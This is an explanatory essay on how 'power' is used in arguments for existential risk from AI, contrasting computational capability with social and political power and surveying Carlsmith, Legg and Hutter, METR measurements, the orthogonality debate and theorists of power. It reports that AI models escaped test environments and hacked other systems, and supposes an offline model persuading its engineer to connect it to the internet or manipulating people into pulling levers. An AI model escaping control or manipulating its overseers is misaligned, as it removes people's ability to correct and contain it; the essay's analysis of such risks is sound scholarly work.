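# Concepts of power in AI risk: computational capability versus social and political power

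## The two notions of power and the charge against the argument

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "power" in at least two senses. One is skill, such as the ability to write software, prove theorems or predict the structure of proteins better than people do. The other is a position among people, such as that of a minister or company able to shape what others do and what happens to them. Researchers who argue that AI could cause human extinction or ruin humanity's future tend to start with power as skill and end with power as position. Whether power as position follows from power as skill is partly a question of logic and partly one of how the world works.

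The first notion, computational capability, is how well a system performs cognitive tasks, given the access and tools that those tasks assume. The second, social power, is the ability to shape what other people do, what institutions decide or who gets which resources, and it includes political and economic power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an online post on AI governance, gives a definition close to the second notion, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber. It describes an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) give examples instead, including the President of the United States, the Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs. A president can have this kind of power without being the best reasoner in the country. "Computing power", usually called compute, is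 the chips and the quantity of calculation used to train or run a system, and it is an input to capability.

### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way, and Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that academic philosophers often use this concept rather than considering extinction alone.

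An agent is a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this agentic planning. The definition is broad enough to include AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and models only the board, but it excludes thermostats.

Misalignment is a fault in a system's aims, not its performance. In Carlsmith's example, a share-trading program that tries to make money, as its designers intended, but picks the wrong share has failed without being misaligned. Even small faults in a system's aims count as misalignment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned.

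Bales defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. Bales distinguishes this from two other cases in which humans lose power, but not because an AI system set out to take it. A group of people might use AI to seize power over everybody else, or AI might make the world so complex that humans can no longer steer it.

### The argument in three lines

In its shortest form, the argument for existential risk from AI runs as follows:

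1. AI systems will become far more capable than people.
2. The more capable party has more power.
3. Whoever has more power decides what happens to the others.

This seems to imply that AI systems will decide what happens to people, and that the result could be catastrophic if those systems are also misaligned agents.

Careful defenders of the argument say more, and Carlsmith uses six premises to reach the conclusion. In public, though, the short form is common. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports on a convention in Las Vegas in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said there that as systems get smarter people will see "more and more ability to escape control". He had actual incidents to point to, so he was doing more than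 playing on a word. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, on the same panel, called AI "such a powerful tool" and warned of harm if people wield it badly. Her "powerful" describes AI's usefulness to the people who control it, whereas Hinton worries that people will lose that control.

The version of the argument on the web page *ten arguments that ai is an existential risk* links competence to power only with the words "and so". In that version, AI systems will be highly competent, "and so gain the power to achieve their goals", after which AIs mostly control the future. Other versions start from natural history. Levinstein and Rushing trace the spirit of the argument to the observation that intelligence is the main reason humans have such control over animals and the earth. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, sceptics describe a cruder form, in which more intelligent species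 "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The argument's weakness appears when "power" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means computational capability, line 2 is trivially true, since it means only that the more capable party is more capable. Line 3 becomes the claim that whoever performs cognitive tasks best decides what happens to everyone else, which few people who have worked in a large organisation would believe.

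If "power" means social power throughout, line 3 is close to a truism, at least where the gap in power is wide. (A narrow lead is not enough, since a president has more social power than any single judge and still loses cases in court.) But line 2 becomes a substantial claim about the world, that skill at cognitive tasks brings command over people and resources. So on either reading of "power", at least one of the two lines needs further argument.

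The word "party" also shifts between individuals and groups. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes "superhuman" systems to be those somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which compares a machine with one person. But social power belongs largely to groups, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the most powerful human actors have been countries, corporations and other groups with technology at their disposal. A system that outperformed every individual at every task on a list could still have to contend with a government.

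### Three diagnoses

The possible faults are easier to tell apart in a simple example. A chess club has forty members, and one of them, Ana, beats all the others. Each spring the members elect a president, who sets the fees, picks the teams and spends the money. Another member predicts that Ana will end up running the club, and whether his reasoning is faulty, and in what way, depends on why he expects this.

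He might say that Ana is the most powerful player in the club, that the most powerful person in a club decides what it does, and that Ana will therefore decide. "Powerful" means good at winning games in the first claim and having influence over the members in the second. This is equivocation, and the conclusion does not follow. The fault is in the form of the argument, so more evidence that Ana is brilliant at chess cannot fix it. The prediction may still be right, since Ana may win the election for reasons the member never mentioned.

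Levinstein and Rushing argue, under the heading "A Pun on Power", that the usual case for AI risk equivocates between two meanings of "power". One is control over resources that matter to humanity, and the other is being well placed to reach one's own goal, whatever that goal is and whatever goes wrong on the way. They argue that an AI system with goals would predictably want the second kind of power, but that it is much less clear that it would want control over humanity's resources, and existential risk depends mainly on such control. Bales also finds an equivocation in a simple version of the argument.

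Suppose the member says instead that Ana wins nearly all her games, that clubs tend to elect their strongest players, and that Ana will therefore probably become president. Each word now keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. The second claim is a bridging premise, which explicitly links skill to office, and anyone can test it by looking up who won past elections. Members may admire strong players and vote for them, or they may choose whoever has free evenings and can read a balance sheet. The argument is well formed, but its bridging premise is unsupported until the member checks the records and finds that they confirm it.

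Hinton has offered a bridging premise for AI. According to TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*, he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI systems will have learned how to manipulate people from everything they have read. Even if they cannot pull levers themselves, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". This claim about persuasion can be tested. The comparison between species is meant to support a broader premise, that greater intelligence brings control over the less intelligent. Carlsmith calls one form of this comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of the mice. *Ten arguments* lists a more general reply, that power takes many forms and an advantage in competence may not outweigh all the others.

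Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few of them consider infrastructure, social agency, the position of the large technology companies or politics. Support for a bridging premise would probably come from work on these topics. However, they searched two academic databases in September 2024, and they cite the observation that publications without peer review, such as blogs, books and commentaries, dominate this debate. Those publications may cover the topics that the reviewed papers neglect.

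The member can also argue from a definition. He defines a "complete player" as somebody who beats the rest at whatever wins offices in chess clubs, which includes playing well, making friends, counting votes and persuading doubters. He concludes that a complete player who stands for president will win. This is hard to dispute, because his definition already includes most of what it takes to become president. But he hasn't shown that Ana is a complete player. Her chess results are little evidence of that, and they don't show whether she wants the job.

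Similarly, some writers build social power into the definition of "capability". Carlsmith says that a system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks which, when performed at a high level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest the word "supercapability" for being highly capable at various tasks that are useful for gaining power. Carlsmith reasonably defines the term this way because he wants to single out the systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he admits that the skills which bring power can change as society and technology change. Grace's definition of "superhuman" does not include social power, so anyone who starts from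 it still has to show how skill would lead to social power.

Definitions of this sort also differ in how much they settle. If "capable" means "able to rule over people in present conditions", a capable system has social power by definition. If it means "better than people at the tasks by which people gain power", a capable system may still lack social power, because it needs access to perform those tasks outside a test, just as the complete player must belong to the club and put her name on the ballot.

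### Why the difference matters

A defender accused of equivocation has to restate the argument with one meaning for each word, which requires no new facts. If the charge is that a premise lacks support, restating the argument doesn't help, and the defender has to produce evidence, for instance about what happened when capable people, organisations or machines tried to turn skill into influence. When a definition already contains the link between skill and influence, the dispute moves to whether anybody will build a system that fits the definition. High scores in mathematics or programming settle only part of that question.

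Critics can also go wrong, because showing that a word has two senses refutes only one wording of the argument, and the danger may remain. Levinstein and Rushing, who argue that the argument is ambiguous, still estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI system will pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show plausibility rather than proof. On that reading, a weakly supported premise makes the conclusion less probable but does not refute it.

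Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds a system far more capable than people, and a 50 per cent chance that such a system, if built, gains decisive social power. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. If we redefine "capable" so that only systems with decisive social power qualify, the step from capability to power becomes certain, but the chance that somebody builds a "capable" system drops to 40 per cent, so the chance of both is still 40 per cent. Somebody who equivocates combines the 80 per cent from the old meaning with the certainty from the new one, and wrongly concludes that the chance of both is 80 per cent.

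## Computational capability and two meanings of intelligence

People who say that AI systems have become more capable may mean that the systems use more compute in training, do better on tests, or are more intelligent. Arguments for existential risk usually rely on intelligence, which is the hardest of these to measure.

### What current measures record

Compute and task performance can grow at different rates. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain this, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration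 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. These estimates are rough. METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. But anyone tracking only Anthropic's compute would have missed the acceleration, which is a problem for laws that use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover.

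Most figures for task performance come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR tests AI systems on more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert 12 hours, not to how long the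 system itself works.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what METR's tasks can measure. The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a correction that METR describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

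Critics also dispute how much skill the figures show. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software development. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI. The horizon at 80 per cent success in that data grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

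For social power, the test conditions matter even more than the score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks automatically, and none involves other autonomous agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. A candidate for public office, by contrast, has a limited budget and rivals who respond to what she does, and she can make mistakes that she can't undo. Voters may also disagree about whether she did a good job.

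The tester also decides in advance what the system may use. The system has a computer, the necessary files and permission to run its code, and it can start without anyone else's agreement. Lee points out that real work often requires dealing with other people, and that its goals may change along the way. Permission can be a problem too. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that the Mythos Preview result won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A time horizon of 16 hours is evidence of what a system can do once it has access, but managers, customers and regulators decide whether it gets it.

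### One model in four positions

If a developer installed identical copies of one model on four computers and gave them the same tools and test, their scores would differ only by chance.

One copy of an AI system runs on a machine with no network connection, and a single engineer reads its answers. It may write an excellent business plan, but the plan has no effect unless she acts on it. Another copy has a bank account containing a million pounds and permission to make payments. It can hire contractors or buy shares until the money runs out or the bank freezes the account.

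A third copy advises a minister. It can't sign anything, but its advice on schools affects millions of children if she follows it. The copy loses this influence if she stops trusting it or loses her job. The last copy runs a power grid. Until the operators take back the controls, it can black out a city without persuading anyone.

All four copies have the same computational capability, but their power differs enormously in both amount and kind. The copy advising the minister may help to change a law, and the copy running the grid can switch off every street lamp in the city, but neither can do what the other can.

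A crude control program could also black out the city if it ran the grid, so a system's position can give it some power however little skill it has. Skill affects what the system does with that position. A poor model would probably waste the million pounds, and a sensible minister would stop listening to its advice. A capable model might even improve its position, for instance if the offline copy persuaded the engineer to connect it to the internet. That would depend on how persuasive the model is, the engineer and the security rules, and a high programming score is weak evidence about any of these.

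The line between ability and access is somewhat blurred. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters, which let a model run the programs it writes. If the offline copy got such a tool, its test scores might rise too. The definition of computational capability mentions the access and tools that a task assumes because scores are comparable only if the systems had similar tools.

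### Intelligence as success across environments

It is easier to confuse ability with position when "intelligence" itself means achieving goals. The best-known definition of this kind comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After reviewing definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

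Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. The environment includes the goal, because it determines what earns reward.
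- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
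- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's overall score, its "universal intelligence".

An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. If an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.5 in the more complex one, the first adds 0.1 to its score and the second adds about 0.0005. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess extremely well but gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. The formula defines intelligence but cannot serve as a practical test, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

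Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this justification. The choice of weights matters for social power because a human society, with its laws, offices and rivalries, would probably take a very long program to describe. If that program were 1,000 bits long, perfect success in the society would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score. Two agents could therefore differ greatly in political skill and have almost the same Υ. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score must perform reasonably well in many complex environments, but a particular human society need not be one of them.

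In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) move directly from this definition to a claim about control. "The more intelligent an agent is," they write, "the more control it will have" over the parts of the environment that relate to its goals. They expect that if two agents of significantly different intelligence have conflicting goals in the same environment, the more intelligent one will usually succeed. They conclude that increasingly intelligent AI systems whose goals conflict with ours will probably at some point achieve those goals at our expense.

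This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because Υ is a weighted total over many environments and a conflict takes place in one. Suppose there were only two environments, a laboratory with a weight of 1/2 and a parliament with a weight of 1/4. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the laboratory and 0.1 in the parliament, so its score is 0.475. Agent B's is 0.5 in the laboratory and 0.6 in the parliament, so its score is 0.4. By this measure A is more intelligent, but B does better in the parliament.

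Legg and Hutter compare two agents by putting each in the same situation in turn, but in a real conflict the agents start from different situations. A prisoner may be much cleverer than the prison governor, but the governor has the keys. Everitt and colleagues say only that the more intelligent agent will "typically" succeed. This bridging premise is a reasonable hypothesis about the world, but in this passage they support it only with the definition.

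Legg and Hutter call agents with very high universal intelligence "extremely powerful and general", meaning that such agents would earn a lot of reward in a wide range of environments. A reader could easily take this as a claim about power over people.

### Patel's objection

In his May essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence was. He answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the criticism, because he had more or less defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

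Patel also considers a narrower definition of intelligence as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes. But the most powerful people are not the best at this either, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He gives no data for this comparison, although researchers have studied cognitive ability among leaders and top earners.

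Patel thinks power comes mostly from "the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you". Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. He also notes that developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think skill at these tasks is strongly correlated with power.

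Legg and Hutter have a good answer to the example of Stalin. Their measure covers a huge range of environments, and Stalin's career shows how he did in only one of them. To estimate his score, we would also need to know how he would have done as a chemist, a chess player or a peasant under another dictator.

Success also isn't proof of intelligence under Legg and Hutter's measure. In one example, a questioner puts twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note, so after a few rounds an intelligent player says "yes" every time. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck". For them, intelligence is choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

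Stalin could order chemists, generals and engineers to do what he wanted, which might count as success in many domains. But anyone who held his office could have given many of the same orders. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the office is part of the environment, μ, and only the way Stalin used it belongs to the agent, π.

This preserves the definition of intelligence but supports Patel's main point. If Stalin's office belongs to his environment, then an AI system's bank account, its permissions and people's trust in it belong to its environment too. A high Υ doesn't show that the system has any of them. Everitt and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that intelligent systems will acquire them or manage without them.

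Intelligence and control are still linked, but more weakly. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Intelligence makes no difference there, or in an environment that never gives any reward. Where actions do matter, better choices bring an agent closer to the best result available from its position. This gives an intelligent system an advantage in many conflicts, but the size of the advantage depends on the system's position.

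One reply to Patel is that social skill is also a cognitive ability. In response to his essay, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a single AI system could combine a great physicist's understanding of nature with Trump's intuitive understanding of people. Patel would probably agree, since he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But a system with this wider intelligence resembles the chess club's "complete player", and METR's time horizons can't identify one because they are based on software tasks that don't require outmanoeuvring rivals or winning over allies.

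Another reader commenting under Patel's essay observed that intelligence can be an important cause of power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter. The reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The comment is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence is irrelevant to power, but Patel claims only that the two are weakly correlated at the extremes.

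The same reader's more serious point was that a single AI system is already a collective. It can copy itself and share memories between the copies, and AI systems can communicate with one another more easily than with people. Compute matters directly here because whoever has more chips can run more copies. Patel's own view of groups supports this reply. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Thousands of cooperating copies might likewise achieve things that a single genius could not.

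Copies may be able to cooperate with one another, but that doesn't guarantee anyone else's cooperation. They aren't citizens who can vote a president into office, and a company made up of copies would still need customers and a legal right to trade. Trevithick's case also shows that a group can gain power from a person's skill while that person gains very little. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, which he finds more plausible than a single AI outthinking the world. So he and the reader who described AI as a collective agree that large numbers of capable AI systems could bring great power. It remains unclear whether the systems or their owners would hold that power.

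### General and instrumental intelligence

Even without any mention of power, the argument for existential risk may use "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

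They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is a slightly simplified form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Together the premises suggest that a superintelligent AI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that people could not stop it.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. If they are right, the argument relies on an equivocation. In the singularity claim, the word means general intelligence like that of humans, but greater. Bostrom, for example, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, the word means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon put Legg and Hutter's definition in this category.

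The obvious way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis would hold if both premises were about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them, so a mind that greatly exceeded ours in every domain should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the singularity claim holds if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Some programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, a program would have to take a wider view and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has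 to keep working out what the problem is and may accept losing a battle to win the war. They ask why a Go program with such a wide view could work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), a mathematician, replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In his view, all intelligence, including the ability to take a wider view, serves some goal. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but he expects it to judge any new goal by the goals it already has. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would switch to protecting ecosystems only if that would produce more paperclips. It usually wouldn't, so the AI would keep its goal.

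He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it found, but promise a mountain of paperclips if the maximiser changed its goal. The maximiser would agree because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a statement and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means the number of games it wins, the statement is false, and greater intelligence would make the program less likely to believe it, just as a more intelligent person is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

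Cannon also posted the argument on the online forum LessWrong, where readers raised similar objections. In the discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one reader pointed out that an agent can consider a moral claim without acting on it. Another offered the counterexample of AIXI-tl, a theoretical AI that would be superintelligent and never abandon its fixed goal, but would need far too much computation to build. Others, including Cannon, answered that this type of system can't reason about its goals, so it doesn't show what happens when an intelligent system does.

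Human beings are a better test, because they can reason about their goals. One reader mentioned Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, along with Hitler and a Buddhist who seeks nirvana. All three had general intelligence and pursued very different goals for long periods. These examples show that general intelligence and the ability to reflect don't lead everyone to the same goals, though they don't prove that an AI would keep a harmful goal.

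A defender can therefore avoid the equivocation by using general intelligence in both premises and accepting that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals. The defender then has to claim that this reflection might not make the goals harmless. Häggström says that for this claim to be false, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he admits that his own defence is partly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Even if all three conditions held, the true morality might favour replacing people with happier beings.

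*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to how some writers use the orthogonality thesis. It argues that they defend only the theoretical possibility that high intelligence could go with bad goals, then rely on a stronger claim that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Häggström's paper makes a weaker claim. He argues that uncertainty about morality lowers the risk but does not remove it, and he estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at somewhere around 10 per cent.

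Most of this dispute is about what a superintelligent AI would want, but the singularity claim also states that such an AI "would be out of human control". One LessWrong reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be out of control. In reply, Müller and Cannon's side confirmed that they had meant "definitely" and allowed that the argument might not need such a strong premise. The weaker premise is easier to accept, but its defenders still have to explain how an AI could escape human control. An offline copy of a model might be excellent at both kinds of reasoning and still depend on an engineer to act on its plans.

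## Social, political and economic power

Ministers, courtiers and military advisers have always needed others to act on their plans, and political theorists have written about this dependence for centuries. The theorists disagree about what power is, but most of their definitions are of two kinds. Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, with or without other people's involvement. Power-over is an agent's ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do.

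Power-to is closer to the origin of the word. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, relates "power" to French and Latin words that mean "to be able". Social Theory Applied's *social theory and the problem of power* (2013) reproduces an argument that the two notions differ in kind. Power over others is relational because it takes at least two people, whereas a person alone can have the power to accomplish something. A woman stranded on an island may have the power to build a hut, but she has power over nobody until another person comes ashore. Getting that person to carry timber would also be accomplishing something, so power-over is one form of power-to.

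### Hobbes, Weber and Dahl

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a classic statement of power-to. The definition mentions no other people, but most of the powers Hobbes then lists work through them. Natural powers, such as unusual strength, prudence or eloquence, or luck bring a man instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, which help him get more power. Friends and servants are power because they are "strengths united". Riches are power if their owner is generous, because they then bring him friends and servants, but a rich miser only attracts envy. Hobbes thought the greatest human power was that of a state, which unites the powers of most men by their consent.

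Hobbes calls the sciences "small Power" because few people have scientific knowledge and only those who have studied a science can recognise it in others. Eloquence brings more power because it looks like prudence. Fortifications and weapons are also power, and Hobbes says that they derive from mathematics but that the public credits the craftsman who makes them. For Hobbes, a talent often brings power through what other people believe about it. Power also tends to grow, because people who need protection attach themselves to anyone with a reputation for power.

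In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. A person can therefore have power without winning every time. Weber thought the concept was too broad to be precise, since any personal quality or set of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose his will. For sociology he preferred the narrower concept of *Herrschaft*, the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command.

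The American political scientist Robert Dahl wanted a definition that researchers could measure. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagines standing on a street corner and "commanding" all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who orders the traffic to turn, when most of it would have gone straight ahead, does have power over the drivers. Dahl concludes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He measures the amount of power, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

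M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, x is reading a certain book over the holidays and B is a student called Jones. If Dahl says nothing, the chance that Jones will read it is 1 in 100. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is 0 and Dahl has no power over Jones by that means. If he threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, the father affects what his son does, but not in the way the father wants.

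Dahl also distinguishes four aspects of power that people often confuse. The base is the resources that A could use, such as a president's veto or charm. Dahl calls it "inert" because it changes nobody's behaviour until A uses it. The means is what A does with those resources, such as threatening a veto. The scope is what A can get B to do, and the amount is M.

Two of his conditions help to identify who really has power. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. Suppose a company's officials obey every new policy its president announces. If the head of sales suggested each policy to the president beforehand, the president may have less power than he seems to.

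Comparing two people's power is harder. Dahl can get each of ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. The New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thinks nobody can say whether he or the police have more power without first deciding that the two kinds of response are comparable. He sees no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale. Any list of the most powerful people in the world depends on such a decision.

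### Agendas and preferences

Dahl's approach works best when people visibly respond to what somebody does. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that some people exercise power by keeping an issue off the agenda, so that nobody has to decide it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that power may also shape what people want, so that they never object. The Encyclopedia of Political Theory (2010) describes agenda setting as a way of structuring "the space of possible actions". It calls Lukes's addition the "third face" of power, which distorts what people take to be their own interests.

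Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the reputation of U.S. Steel, which had built Gary and dominated its economy. The company hardly needed to campaign, because people anticipated how it would react. The matter did not come to a vote in the 1950s, so anyone who studied only the council's votes from that decade would have missed the company's influence.

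Dahl's definition can cover this case, because keeping quiet is also behaviour. If Gary's residents would have demanded clean air without the company's influence, the company had power over them. It is difficult to find out what they would have done, though Crenson could at least compare Gary with East Chicago. Lukes's third face is harder to study, because people who seem content may have been misled about their interests or may simply be content. A researcher who says they have been misled needs other evidence, such as what they ask for once the influence weakens.

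Weber, Dahl and Lukes, in his 1974 work, were all concerned with power-over. Lukes later wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that power is "a potentiality, not an actuality", which fits both families. A creditor who could ruin a debtor has power over him even if she never calls in the loan. Such unexercised power is central to Philip Pettit's account of domination.

### Acting together

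According to *In Arendt's own words* (2008), a selection of her remarks, the philosopher Hannah Arendt defined power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert" and rejected the idea that it is basically command. She complained that political scientists failed to distinguish power from strength, force, authority and violence. In her view, power never belongs to an individual, and a group has it only while the group keeps together, whereas one person can have strength. In Arendt's vocabulary, the cleverest member of a committee has a kind of strength, but power exists only once other members act with her.

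The Stanford Encyclopedia puts Arendt with Hobbes among the theorists of power-to, but Hobbes starts with one man's means and adds those of his friends, while Arendt thinks only a group of people can have power. Arendt (1969), in *hannah arendt on the relationship between violence and power*, argues that power needs no justification because it is part of the existence of any political community. It does need legitimacy, which comes from the way people originally got together. She holds that violence can be justified by its purpose, as in self-defence, but can never be legitimate.

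This view helps to explain why well-armed governments sometimes collapse within days. If soldiers and officials stop obeying, the government still has its weapons but nobody to use them. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* explains that Arendt saw violence as a sign of declining power, because governments turn to it when people will no longer work with them willingly. In her example, only perfectly obedient "robot soldiers" could free rulers from depending on citizens' support.

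A gunman who takes somebody's wallet has power over the victim in Weber's and Dahl's sense, while Arendt would say that he has used violence. All three could agree about what happened, so this part of their disagreement is about words. Whether a ruler can govern for long by violence alone is a question of fact, and on that question Weber is closer to Arendt than his definition of power suggests. He says that a ruler whose subjects are helpless may stop even pretending to them that his rule is legitimate. But the ruler still needs guards and officials, and the basis on which they obey him matters a great deal. He may need the support of only a few thousand people rather than the whole population.

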